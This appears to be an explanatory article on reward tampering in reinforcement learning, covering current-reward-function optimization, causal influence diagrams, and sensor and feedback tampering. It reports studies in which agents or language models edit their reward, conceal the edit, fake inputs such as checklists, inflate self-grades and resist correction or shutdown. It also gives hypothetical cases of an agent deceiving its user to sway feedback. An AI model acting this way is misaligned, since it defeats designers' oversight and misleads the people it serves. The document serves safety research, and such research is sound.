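# Reward tampering that current-reward-function optimization does not prevent

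## What current-reward-function optimization changes

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by scoring what it does. At each step the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, its reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training searches for the policy that collects the most reward over a whole run, or episode. The method has found strategies in chess, Go and StarCraft that no human player had thought of. But something in the world has to compute the reward, and an agent that can interfere with it may find it easier to raise its reward that way than by doing the task. Researchers call this interference reward tampering.

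*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) named current-reward-function optimization, a proposed defence against reward tampering. The agent still maximizes reward, but it judges every future it considers with its current reward function, so it gains nothing by rewriting that function. Reward also depends on sensor readings, which an agent can fake, and often on human feedback, which an agent can sway. Showing that an agent has no reason to tamper with these inputs needs a separate argument.

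### The rocks-and-diamonds gridworld

Everitt and Hutter use a toy environment in the style of Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing crates. The agent moves around a small grid with one diamond and three rocks, which it can push into a goal area. The designers want the diamond in the goal area and the rocks kept out. The state is the position of everything on the grid, the actions are moves, and the reward at each step is the number of diamonds minus the number of rocks in the goal area.

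Formally, this is a Markov decision process. A transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function R(s) assigns each state a number, and a policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. In the textbook version, R is outside the world, so no action can affect it, but for a physical robot, R is a program on a computer in the same world as the robot.

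To model that, Everitt and Hutter put two extra tiles on the grid, Θ_diamond and Θ_rock. Each tile holds +1 or −1 and flips whenever the agent stands on it. The reward at time t is then

R_t = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in goal area).

The two tiles together are the reward parameter, Θ, and Θ_t is its setting at time t. The implemented reward function is the program that turns the state into a number, using the formula and the tiles' current values. The intended reward function rewards exactly the task the designers have in mind, here +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, and its parameter setting is Θ*. The two functions agree at the start of the episode and differ after a flip. The observed reward, which is the number that reaches the agent, then follows the implemented function.

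Tiles that rewrite the scoring rule have real counterparts. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves, and a program trained on the score could in principle use it to set the score. Everitt and Hutter also mention Olds and Milner's 1954 experiments, in which rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre pressed the button that activated it until they forgot to eat and sleep.

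### One subscript

Split the full state of the grid into two parts: S_t, which covers the agent, the rocks and the diamonds, and Θ_t, which covers the two tiles. A standard agent choosing its action at time k, in an episode that ends at time m, picks the policy with the highest expected value of

the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t), for t = k, …, m.

A current-reward-function agent picks the policy with the highest expected value of

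the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k), for t = k, …, m.

The two objectives differ only in the subscript on Θ. The standard agent scores each future state with the reward function that will be in force when that state arrives, while the current-reward-function agent scores all of them with the function in force when it chooses.

In the simplest version, the agent uses its predictive model of how the world responds to its actions to simulate the states that each candidate policy would lead to. It scores each simulated state with the current reward function and adds up the rewards for each policy. It then takes the first action of the policy with the highest total and repeats the process at the next step with whatever reward function is then in force. This requires the agent to be able to find out what reward a state would bring without visiting it, which Everitt and Hutter call query access.

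In this example, one diamond and one rock are within reach, and the tiles start at +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The table gives the score per step once the objects are in place.

| Outcome | Standard agent's score | Current-reward-function agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in the goal area, tiles untouched | 1 | 1 |
| Diamond and rock in the goal area, tiles untouched | 0 | 0 |
| Diamond and rock in the goal area, rock tile flipped to +1 | 2 | 0 |

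The last row is best for the standard agent, and the detour over the rock tile is worthwhile as long as the episode has at least a few steps left. For the current-reward-function agent, the last row is no better than the middle one. This agent values the rock at −1, because the tile holds −1 when the agent decides, so the total is 1 − 1 = 0. It delivers the diamond and leaves the rock alone.

The environment is the same in both columns. The agent can still flip the tile, and if it did so and pushed the rock in, the observed reward would still rise to 2. Everitt and Hutter deliberately chose a remedy that removes the agent's reason to tamper. Designers could also isolate or encrypt the reward function, but the two researchers expect a sufficiently capable agent to get around most such barriers.

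The agent cannot tamper with Θ_k, the reward function it is using at time k, even though it would score higher if that function gave larger rewards. Θ_k is already fixed when the agent chooses its action at time k, and an action cannot change the past.

Planning with a model does not give this protection by itself. Many model-based agents learn to predict the reward signal from the rewards they have received. If such an agent walks over the tiles by accident a couple of times, a good model will learn that the flipped tile leads to higher reward. The agent will then predict more reward from tampering and favour it. Its code looks much the same as a current-reward-function optimizer's, since both simulate plans, score them and choose one, but this agent scores plans by the reward it expects to observe, which tampering raises.

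In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter tested current-reward-function optimization on a variant of the grid. As in the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, words in the environment set the rules, and the agent could push the words around. The grid held more rocks than diamonds, so pushing the reward word to "rocks" gave more observed reward. A standard agent quickly learned to do this, but the current-reward-function agent did not tamper. The standard agent got more observed reward but collected far fewer diamonds.

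The three researchers tested an agent that learned two value functions instead of planning with a model. One estimated future rocks in the goal area, the other estimated future diamonds, and the agent maximized whichever the current setting of Θ called for. This method is clever, but the test favored it, because the designers knew in advance that reward could depend only on rocks or diamonds and knew which objects on the grid encoded the choice. The experiment confirms that the changed subscript has the predicted effect when the objective can be written down cleanly. It provides little evidence about how hard that is in other settings, and the researchers list practical and scalable algorithms as the next step.

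### Causal influence diagrams

A gridworld can show that one agent in one environment declines to tamper. Everitt and Hutter use causal influence diagrams to make claims about every environment with a certain structure. These diagrams are graphs of decisions, events and rewards, with arrows that show what can affect what.

In the graphs, squares are decisions, diamonds are utilities, and circles are everything else, such as the state of the grid or the setting of a tile. The agent maximizes the sum of the utilities, which in reinforcement learning are the rewards. A solid arrow into a circle or a diamond means causal influence. A dotted arrow into a square means information. The agent knows the value of the node the arrow comes from when it decides, and its policy can depend only on nodes linked to the decision this way. The arrows never form a loop.

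In a diagram of the grid with modifiable tiles, the first action, A_1, has arrows to the next state, S_2, and the next reward parameter, Θ_2, and both of these have arrows to the reward, R_2. The agent can therefore raise its reward either by moving diamonds (A_1 → S_2 → R_2) or by flipping tiles (A_1 → Θ_2 → R_2).

This reading relies on the rule that an agent can have an instrumental goal to influence a variable only if a directed path runs from one of its decisions, through that variable, to a reward. An instrumental goal here is an effect that the agent can bring about and that raises the reward it is maximizing, so the decision must be able to affect the variable, and the variable must be able to affect the reward.

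In the diagram for a current-reward-function agent at time 1, arrows lead from the states and Θ_1 to the rewards it maximizes. The arrow from Θ_2 to the reward is gone, which removes the tile-flipping route. Θ_1 affects every reward, but no arrow leads to it from A_1, because Θ_1 comes before A_1.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, turned the rule into a theorem. They first define an instrumental control incentive without mentioning graphs. An agent has this incentive on a variable X if, under every optimal policy, expected utility would change if X behaved as though the agent had made some other decision d while everything else went on as before. The definition excludes side effects, so the agent has no such incentive on a variable that no reward depends on, even if every optimal policy shifts it.

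By the theorem, a diagram admits such an incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through X to a utility. A diagram admits an incentive if the incentive exists in at least one environment the diagram fits. A single diagram fits many environments because it records which variables can affect which others, but not by how much or in which direction.

If the diagram has no path from the decision to X, or none from X to a utility, the agent has no incentive to influence X. In the first case, X takes the same value whatever the agent does; in the second, no change in X affects total utility. This holds for every environment that fits the diagram. The presence of both paths shows only that an incentive is possible. If the grid has no rocks, for example, the diagram still has every arrow, including those through Θ_2, but the agent gains nothing by flipping the rock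 tile. Everitt and Hutter note a similar exception for a reward function that already gives the maximum reward in every state. This is why they write that standard agents "may" have an incentive to tamper, but state flatly that certain other designs have none.

The guarantee assumes that the causal diagram is accurate, so it does not apply to a real system with a causal relationship that the designers left out. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires knowing these relationships in advance and cannot compare the strength of two incentives. They add that designers often know the relevant relationships, since many follow directly from how the designers built the agent and its objective.

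A second example in *Agent Incentives* is a recommender system that picks posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the system may have an incentive to make the user more excitable and hence more predictable. The proposed fix is to reward the system for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user's preferences would predict. Changing the user's opinions then doesn't increase the reward, provided the model accurately predicts what the original user would have clicked on. This closely resembles current-reward-function optimization, because in both cases the designers score outcomes by a standard that the agent's actions cannot change.

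A further rule covers variables that affect the reward only through the agent's own later actions. The agent can gain only better information by influencing such a variable. For example, it might walk to a spot with a better view of the goal area, and the view would affect reward only by changing what it does next. Everitt and Hutter do not count gaining information this way as tampering, and usually it is welcome. If the information could never improve the decision, one can delete the dotted arrow before reading the diagram.

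This second rule assumes that the later decision serves the same objective as the earlier one. That assumption fails when the reward function may change in between, so Everitt and Hutter draw the later action as if it belonged to a different agent. A path through another agent's decision can carry a motive for control, just as a path through any other part of the environment can. The formal theorems in *Agent Incentives* are for diagrams with a single decision, which includes the case of an agent choosing its whole policy at once. To apply them to a chain of decisions under different reward functions, one first has to specify how the later decisions will be made.

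### When the function changes along the way

The agent at time 1 optimizes Θ_1 and the agent at time 2 optimizes Θ_2, so if the two differ, the behaviour can be inconsistent over time. For example, an agent that has been hauling rocks into the goal area may turn round and haul them out again. Designers can choose whether the agent plans for this. A TI-considering agent (TI stands for time-inconsistency) predicts that a changed reward function would govern its later self, and works backwards from the end of the episode. Since a later self with other aims would do less for its present ones, it has an instrumental goal to keep its function as it is, along the path A_1 → Θ_2 → A_2 → S_3 → reward. It therefore guards the function against accidents, but it also tends to resist designers who try to correct a mistake. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its present function would govern all its later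 actions, even though it will not. Nothing in its calculation depends on Θ_2, so it has no reason to block corrections or avoid accidents, and it will walk over reward-changing tiles if they lie on the shortest way to the diamond. The 2019 paper calls the two designs TI-aware and TI-unaware.

### Where the idea came from

Everitt and Hutter suggest that Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the problem. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for rewrites, once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Such a program could rewrite its own goals, but in Schmidhuber's design it judges usefulness by its current utility function. To adopt new values, it would first have to prove that adopting them is better by its current ones. Declaring itself perfectly satisfied would seldom meet that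 standard.

Several people worked on related questions around 2011. Dewey proposed agents that learn their utility function as they interact with the world, whereas a standard agent takes the latest reward as its utility. Orseau and Ring studied agents that can modify their own code, and discussed a way of valuing the future that amounts to what is now called the TI-considering design. Hibbard, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), proved that an agent will not change its utility function if it modifies itself only when its current calculation shows a strict gain.

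*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares the variants and proves a theorem about each. The hedonistic agent, which corresponds to the standard agent above, judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then. Its best policy is to install a function that always returns the maximum. If utility is capped at 1 per step and the discount factor is γ, this policy has a value of 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible. In the paper's example, a chess program finds a bug in its text interface and submits a command that sets its utility to 1 regardless of the position. After that, it only has to make sure that nobody changes it back.

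Their ignorant agent, the forerunner of the TI-ignoring agent, uses its present utility function but ignores how self-modification would affect its later behaviour. It is indifferent to modifying itself and might do so by accident. Their realistic agent also uses its present function but takes this effect into account, as a TI-considering agent does. Hibbard had proved that some optimal policy avoids self-modification. They proved that, along the course the realistic agent actually takes, every optimal policy makes only modifications that lose no value by the original function. This stronger result is more useful for safety because it rules out harmful modifications, as judged by that function, on that course. They also listed resistance to correction among the realistic agent's problems.

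In a footnote to the chess example, Everitt and colleagues point out that the theorem does not rule out all tampering. The realistic agent will not replace its utility function, but it may still modify the chessboard program to report wins that never happened. The utility function would then be unchanged but would be evaluating false reports.

### What reward depends on

The chessboard example suggests classifying reward tampering by what the agent interferes with. In reward function tampering, the agent changes the implemented reward function itself, for instance by flipping a tile or editing a program. In input tampering, it changes the information the function receives about the world, for instance by taping a picture of a diamond over the camera. The extreme case is Ring and Orseau's "delusion box", a device that lets an agent control its own observations. In feedback tampering, which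 is possible when people train the function on their judgments, the agent influences those people or the record of their judgments.

Everitt and Hutter's 2019 paper treats reward function tampering, feedback tampering and input tampering as three separate problems, each with its own diagrams and remedies. The 2021 revision, which they wrote with Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna, keeps input tampering separate but counts feedback tampering as a kind of reward function tampering. There is a good case for this grouping, because if the training data determine the function, corrupting the data is one way of changing the function, and in a diagram both appear as paths through Θ. The older division is still useful in practice, because securing the program that computes the reward does not stop the agent from flattering the user who gives feedback.

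None of the three covers every change to the reward process. Designers who flip the rock tile because they have changed their minds are correcting the agent, and an agent that rolls over the tile on its way elsewhere changes the reward process by accident. Everitt and Hutter distinguish these cases by what started the change and whether it serves the user or only the agent's objective.

In reward gaming, the agent exploits a badly written reward function without altering the function, its inputs or its training data. Suppose the designers typed +1 for rocks by mistake. An agent that fills the goal area with rocks is then doing exactly what the function rewards, though the heap of rocks looks the same as it would after a flipped tile. Current-reward-function optimization does not prevent this, because the mistaken function is the current one and the agent will pursue it. It may even make things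 worse, since a TI-considering agent would also try to keep the mistake in place. Everitt and Hutter think a promising remedy is to let people keep correcting the function with feedback while the agent acts, but that gives the agent a stream of human judgments to influence.

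## Corrupting the sensors and other inputs to reward

In the grid with the two tiles, the implemented reward function has direct access to the number of rocks and diamonds in the goal area. Reward programs outside toy environments rarely have such access. They compute reward from inputs such as a camera image, a GPS coordinate or a file of test results. An agent that can change these inputs can raise its reward without changing the program, and current-reward-function optimization does not prevent this.

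### A lens between the world and the reward

Everitt and Hutter model the problem by adding one stage to the grid. S_t is still the state of the grid at time t. The reward function no longer receives S_t, only an observation, O_t, which an observation function produces from the state:

O_t = O(S_t; Θ^O_t).

The parameter Θ^O_t determines how states turn into observations at time t, much as Θ_t determines how the reward function scores those observations. For a camera, Θ^O_t includes where the lens points and whether anything is stuck to it. The reward may depend on the whole history of observations and actions, but here we let it depend only on the latest observation, so R_t = R(O_t; Θ_t).

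If the agent can reach both the reward program and the camera, three routes lead from its first action to its next reward:

- A_1 → S_2 → O_2 → R_2: the agent moves the diamond, and the camera records it.
- A_1 → Θ_2 → R_2: the agent changes the reward function.
- A_1 → Θ^O_2 → O_2 → R_2: the agent changes what the camera shows.

A current-reward-function agent at time k maximizes the expected sum of R(O_t; Θ_k) for t = k, …, m. Using Θ_k instead of Θ_t removes the incentive to tamper with the reward function but not the incentive to tamper with the camera, because O_t is still the observation that will actually arrive at time t, including the effect of any tape on the camera.

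The agent plans as before, except that it now forecasts and scores observations instead of states. A good predictive model forecasts the effect of tape on the lens as accurately as the effect of pushing a diamond, so a better model only makes it easier for the agent to find the tampering. This is true of both TI-considering and TI-ignoring agents. A TI-considering agent guards its reward function against change, but here that function rewards the images a taped lens produces.

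### Four fake diamonds

Everitt and Hutter built a version of the gridworld to illustrate this. The agent sees only the four tiles above and to the right of it, and its reward is the number of diamonds in the most recent observation of the goal area. The grid has one real diamond and two special tiles. Each visit to the first special tile adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, and each visit to the second adds a fake rock. The fakes move with the agent's view, like pictures taped to a camera lens. If the agent tries to add a fifth fake, they all disappear. The agent gets the most observed reward by covering all four visible tiles with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area.

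On that grid, Everitt and Hutter's honest plan is to go one step up and one step right, then stop. After those 2 steps the agent earns 1 per step. They give no step count for the taping, so this simplified calculation assumes that it takes 8 steps, including the walk to the goal area, and that the agent then earns 4 per step. Over an episode of T steps, the agent collects T − 2 with the honest plan and 4(T − 8) with the tampering plan. These are equal when T = 10.

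| Steps in the episode | Honest plan | Tampering plan |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 20 | 18 | 48 |
| 100 | 98 | 368 |

The tampering plan never puts the diamond in the goal area.

The 8 steps for taping are a guess, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. If taping takes c steps, the plans tie at (4c − 2)/3 steps, so raising c from 8 to 20 moves the tie from 10 steps to 26. Making the lens hard to reach therefore mainly protects short episodes.

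A current-reward-function agent gained nothing by flipping the rock tile, because its reward function at the time of the decision still counted a rock as −1. In the taped-camera grid, the agent's current function gives 48 for tampering and 18 for working without tampering, because it adds 1 for every diamond in the picture and the taped picture shows four. Nobody has changed the function, so the agent has no earlier, better version to evaluate its plans with.

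In principle, the reward function could avoid this problem by taking the agent's past actions into account. Everitt and Hutter point out that if some deterministic policy reliably does the task, there is also a reward function that gives reward only while the agent has followed that policy. In this grid, it would reward only the sequence up, right, stop. But designers who know the right moves in advance could simply program them. They use reinforcement learning because they want to reward the finished task and let the agent work out how to do it, so they still need a way to tell whether the task is finished.

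### Why not freeze the camera too?

If holding Θ fixed removes the motive to change the reward function, holding Θ^O fixed should remove the motive to change the camera. The agent would maximize the expected sum of

R(O(S_t; Θ^O_k); Θ_k),

that is, it would score every future state by what the camera in its present condition would show of it. Later tape would then have no effect on the score, and the route through Θ^O_2 would disappear from the diagram. On paper this works just as well as the original fix.

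Everitt and Hutter considered this and decided against it because the two functions take different kinds of input. A reward function takes a string of bits, so the agent can compute the reward for any string, including an image that no camera ever took. An observation function takes a state of the world. To query it, the agent would have to find out what the camera, with its lens in its present condition, would show if the diamond were two tiles to the left, and no program on the robot takes a state of the world as input. The light, the lens and the sensor's electronics carry out the function, and they only evaluate it for the actual state of the world.

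Designers usually wrote the reward program, and it runs on a computer nearby, so they can give the agent a copy. But the process that turns a room into an image is normally far too complicated to write down. The gridworld is a bit misleading here, since its observation function is a few lines of code that the designers could easily freeze.

An agent could avoid the difficulty by estimating the state and passing that estimate to a model of the clean camera. But if the estimate is trustworthy, the agent hardly needs the simulated camera, because the designers could compute the reward directly from the estimate.

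### Turning the head and covering the lens

Everitt and Hutter say that an agent tampers with the input when it takes the relationship between its surroundings and its observations outside the "intended range of variation". A robot with a camera on its head changes the relationship between the room and the image every time it looks around. If every such change counted as tampering, the robot could not look around without tampering.

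The relationship in question is between the observation and the features of the world that matter for the task, such as where the diamonds are. The definition uses these features because one based on the full state of the world would miss the obvious cases. If the robot tapes a photograph of a diamond to the camera lens, the camera correctly shows what is in front of it, so the observation still matches the full state. The fault appears only when one compares the image with the number of diamonds.

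They loosely suggest judging the relationship by how the observation would differ if someone had changed a relevant feature a moment earlier. Suppose someone takes the diamond out of the goal area. An untouched camera pointing there shows an empty goal area, while a taped one still shows four diamonds. A camera pointing at the ceiling also misses the change, but the designers expect the robot to look at the ceiling sometimes, and it can look back at the goal area.

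So whether an action counts as tampering depends on what the designers intended, and the causal diagram does not contain that information. Turning the head and taping the lens both affect the observation through the path A_1 → Θ^O_2 → O_2. A designer who sees this path knows that tampering is possible but cannot delete the path without also stopping the robot from looking around. Some cases are easy to classify, such as Everitt and Hutter's hypothetical self-driving car that stops driving when it finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination. A harder case is a robot that parks where a crate hides the rocks from its camera. It has only moved, which the designers allow, yet they would object to the result.

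One could also classify all of this as reward gaming, since a better reward function would not have given reward for the photograph, and Everitt and Hutter accept that input tampering is a special case of gaming in this sense. The separate name is still useful because tape on the lens gives false information to a function that rewards the right thing. If the designers instead type +1 for rocks by mistake, the function rewards the wrong thing even with accurate information, so protecting the camera would not help.

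### The delusion box

In 2011, before the gridworld, Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* described a "delusion box", which lets an agent feed itself false observations, and asked what different kinds of agent would do with one. Their agents are versions of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with what it has seen and plans optimally across them. AIXI is not computable, but it is useful for thinking about what very capable agents would do.

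The box sits between the environment and the agent. At each step the agent's action has two parts, an ordinary action and a small program for the box. The box runs the program on the incoming observation and passes the result to the agent. At the start, the program leaves observations unchanged. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become as confident as necessary that the box exists. They present their results as "statements" supported by "arguments", and say that these are less rigorous than theorems and proofs.

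The reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so it can program the box to show a reward of 1, the maximum, at every step. Suppose it gives probability p to the existence of the box. Using the box is then worth at least p per step. Ignoring the box is worth at most p·r̄ + (1 − p)·1, where r̄ is the expected reward from honest behaviour if there is a box, and the 1 generously assumes a perfect score in any world without one. Using the box comes out ahead once

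p > 1/(2 − r̄).

An agent that expects 0.5 per step from honest work will therefore switch by the time p reaches two thirds. One that expects 0.9 may not switch until p is about 0.91. A higher r̄ delays the switch, but if r̄ is below 1, the agent will use the box once it is confident enough.

The goal-seeking agent most resembles a current-reward-function agent. Its goal is written into a utility function that never changes and depends only on observations. It gets utility once, when the observations satisfy the goal, and each step of delay halves the value. If the shortest convincing sequence of observations takes n steps and really achieving the goal takes l steps, the agent uses the box once p > 2^(n − l). With n = 3 and l = 10, the threshold is 1/128, so a suspicion of less than 1% is enough. Fixing the goal doesn't prevent this, because the box satisfies the goal faster than the real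 task does. Ring and Orseau add in a footnote that Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine, a self-rewriting program that judges changes by its current utility function, would not prevent the use of the box either.

They also considered an agent that earns utility for every observation it predicts correctly. It will use the box to produce a perfectly predictable sequence. They argue that the agent makes fewer mistakes learning that the environment contains a box than learning everything else about the environment, so it finds the box first and then uses it to block out the rest.

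Only the knowledge-seeking agent resisted the box. It values ruling out as many candidate environments as it can, and it learns nothing about the world behind the box from observations it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argue that the optimal version, which plans using the true environment, will not use the box consistently, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI. That conclusion goes well beyond the argument. The agent values diamonds only for what it can learn from them, so someone who wants diamonds delivered would still need another agent.

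The second half of Ring and Orseau's paper gives a reason to doubt that an agent with a delusion box would be harmless, even though it has everything it wants. They let the environment modify the agent's code, so the agent can lose the ability to keep its box running. In a simplified case, the optimal reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code, because its reward is 1 for as long as it survives intact and it has nothing else to optimize. A goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe place to use its box, and Ring and Orseau list hiding, negotiating and eliminating threats among the ways to make a place safe.

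### Sharing a sensor with the reward function

If the agent and the reward function share a camera, taping over the lens also blocks the agent's own view. The agent needs observations to choose good actions, and those actions affect later rewards, along the path O_t → A_t → R_{t+1}. Everitt and Hutter say this somewhat reduces the motive to tamper. If the agent and the reward function have different sensors, the agent can cover the reward function's sensor without impairing its own view.

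Ring and Orseau's agents illustrate both arrangements. The reinforcement-learning agent's observation has a reward part and an information part. The delusion box can overwrite the reward and leave the information alone, so this agent can still see the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, which blinds them, but Ring and Orseau argue that they would use the box anyway.

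Blocking its own view hurts the agent only to the extent that it still needs to see. In the taped-camera grid, the fourth fake diamond covers the last visible tile, so the agent can no longer see anything real. But nothing in the grid moves by itself, and the agent already knows the way to the goal area, where it only has to stand still. If people might come and peel off the tape, the agent would have a reason to keep watch, but it could do that by leaving one tile uncovered and accepting a reward of 3 per step, still three times what it would get without tampering.

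Designers therefore face a tradeoff. Giving the reward function its own camera, mounted out of reach, makes tampering harder, but an agent that does reach the camera loses nothing by covering it. A camera that the reward function shares with the agent is easy to cover, but in a changing environment the agent has some reason to keep it clear.

### Trained agents that alter what the scorer reads

Most experiments on sensor tampering train standard reinforcement-learning agents. They are still relevant to current-reward-function optimization because the two objectives differ only when the reward function can change. In an environment where the agent cannot change the reward function, Θ_t equals Θ_k at every step, so a standard agent and a current-reward-function agent maximize the same sum. If tampering with a sensor is optimal for the standard agent, it is also optimal for the current-reward-function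 agent.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses a small gridworld of this kind, called Camera Dropbox. The agent has to push a box into a hole, and a camera watching the hole ends the episode when it sees a box go in. There are two boxes, and the agent earns 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want only one box in the hole. But if the agent first pushes a box in front of the camera, the episode continues after the first score, and the agent can push in the other box too. The second box earns as much as a hundred steps lose, so the detour easily increases the agent's total reward. The camera is separate from the agent's own observations and only ends the episode, so the agent loses no information by blocking it.

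The researchers varied the optimization horizon, the number of future steps that count when training evaluates an action. With a long horizon, the agent learned to block the camera. With a horizon of one step, and an added reward for moves that an overseer with good foresight would approve of, it delivered a single box. Blocking the camera earns no immediate reward, so an agent that only counts immediate reward has no reason to do it. The taped-camera grid shows the same pattern, with tampering earning less than not tampering when the horizon is below ten steps and more when it is above. But when the researchers added noise to the overseer's foresight, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well.

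The main result comes from an exact calculation over a small grid, but the team also trained a neural network with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the rates from the team's released data. On a 4×4 board with a limit of 50 steps, ordinary training produced an agent that blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases and did the intended task in 7.7%. With one-step training and exact approval, the rates were 0.0% and 99.9%. These figures come from the original data, so they are not an independent replication. Heath also ran short pilots that replaced the exact approval with a learned classifier. The best pilot showed no tampering, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. The pilots used at most 3,072 training steps, against about a million in the original, so the agents had barely learned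 to do anything, and the absence of tampering is weak evidence that learned approval prevents it.

In language models, false inputs are easy to confuse with edits to the scorer. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) contains examples of both. Researchers trained a model in a series of environments that offered increasingly serious ways to cheat. In an early one, the model could echo the user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished tasks looked finished. In the last, which the researchers did not use for training, it could edit the part of a version of its own code that set its reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, about 0.14%, and in seven of those it also concealed the edit. A model trained only to be helpful never edited its reward in 100,000 trials.

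Those 45 trials are reward function tampering, which current-reward-function optimization addresses. Altering the checklist is input tampering, because it leaves the scorer's code unchanged but gives false information to whatever reads the checklist. The model learned to alter the checklist before it went on to edit its reward, so a defence that covers only the reward function would take effect only at the last stage. In this artificial set-up, the researchers deliberately rewarded dishonest behaviour, told the model that it was in training and gave it a hidden scratchpad for planning. They claimed only that a model can, in principle, come to tamper with its reward after learning milder ways to cheat, and made no claim about how deployed models behave.

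Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, studied the input route on its own. They begin with a short proof. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and suppose that one action always produces an observed reward of 1, whatever the state of the world, and that it is always available. Suppose also that honest actions earn at most r_task, which is less than 1. Let γ be the discount factor, the weight on each further step. An agent that tampers at every step collects 1/(1 − γ), the most that anyone could. An agent that acts honestly now and optimally afterwards gets at most r_task + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least

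1 − r_task,

which is positive for every γ, so tampering wins even for an agent that cares only about the next step. The taped-camera grid gives a gentler result because taping takes eight unpaid steps. The proof assumes that cost away. It also never changes the reward function, so it applies to a current-reward-function agent without modification.

Africa and Ting designed their experiment so that the assumptions would nearly hold. They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing a news article in one sentence. In the control condition, the reward was an external score of the answer. In the Selfgrade condition, the model also graded its own answer, and that grade was the reward. In the Honest condition, the model also graded itself, but the reward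 was based on the external score instead. Since Honest and Selfgrade use the same prompt, any extra inflation in Selfgrade comes from using the model's own grade as its reward.

On summarization, Llama's reward under Selfgrade climbed to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control condition both were around 0.20. The average grade exceeded the average accuracy by about 0.92 under Selfgrade and by about 0.55 under Honest, where the grade did not affect reward. So more than half of the inflation occurred without any link to reward, and the link added about 0.37. On film reviews the Selfgrade gap was only about 0.20. Africa and Ting suspect that a guaranteed reward influences a model more when good work is hard to recognize. On arithmetic, Mistral inflated its grades but kept an accuracy of 0.75.

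This is clean evidence about a very simple case. The reward program copies a number that the designers ask the model to write, so writing a high one takes no planning or discovery, and one could reasonably call this a badly designed reward. Llama also had little to lose on summarization, since honest training only got it to 0.20. Africa and Ting acknowledge that larger models might resist the temptation or exploit the setup more subtly. They also warn that cutting the link between grade and reward may not be enough for a model that understands its situation, because people read the grades too and may rely on them when deciding how far to trust the model or what to train it on next.

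## Corrupting the human feedback that trains the reward function

Most useful tasks are hard to put into a formula, so designers often train the reward function on human judgments. In online reward modelling, this training continues while the agent acts. At each step t the user may give some feedback, D_t, for example by choosing the better of two stretches of behaviour, demonstrating the task or giving a verbal instruction. A program called the reward model, RM, turns all the feedback so far into the reward parameter,

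Θ_t = RM(D_1, …, D_t),

and the agent's reward at that step is R_t = R(S_t; Θ_t).

Training online lets people react to what the agent actually does. If it has found a degenerate way to score well, they can mark that behaviour down. But the feedback a person gives depends on the state of the world, and the agent's actions change that state. Its first action can therefore reach its next reward in two ways:

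- A_1 → S_2 → R_2: the agent changes the world, and the reward function scores the result.
- A_1 → S_2 → D_2 → Θ_2 → R_2: the agent changes the feedback, and the feedback changes the scoring.

Everitt and Hutter call a reward model naive if it takes all feedback at face value. A standard agent with a naive reward model may have an instrumental goal to tamper with the feedback, since it maximizes the sum of the R_t regardless of how each Θ_t came about.

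Their hypothetical examples vary a lot in how easy they would be to prevent. A program that runs a city's water, electricity and budget learns the residents' preferences from a web form. It discovers that it can fill in the form itself, and soon it approves everything it does. The language models that Africa and Ting allowed to grade their own answers in 2025 were in much the same position. In another example, a robot with a feedback button on its head bangs its head against a wall to press the button. Checking who submits the form would prevent the first problem, and moving the button would prevent the second. A third example is harder to prevent. A robot finds rocks easier to collect than diamonds, so it tells its user that people who ask for rocks will enjoy great luxury in the afterlife, and then asks what he would like. Securing the feedback channel would not help, because the user answers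 freely and through the proper channel.

### The expert and the fool

The appendix to the 2019 paper gives a version of the rocks-and-diamonds task that can be worked through by hand. The user wants either rocks or diamonds, each with probability 0.5. At the start, an expert who always tells the truth reports which one. The agent then acts twice. Each time, it can try to gather a rock, which always succeeds, try to gather a diamond, which succeeds with probability 0.25, or ask someone for new feedback. One of the people it can ask is a fool who always says "rock". Successfully gathering an item earns 1 if the item matches the most recent feedback, and everything else earns 0.

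Everitt and Hutter calculate the expected rewards when the user wants diamonds. An agent that tries for a diamond twice has an expected reward of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. An agent that first asks the fool earns nothing for asking, but the reward model then rewards rocks, so the agent gathers a rock and earns 1. The standard agent therefore asks the fool.

If the user wants rocks, the expert has already said so, and the best the agent can do is gather two. The table also shows the reward that the intended function would give.

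| User wants | Plan | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks | Gather rocks twice | 2 | 2 |
| Diamonds | Try for diamonds twice | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Diamonds | Ask the fool, then gather a rock | 1 | 0 |

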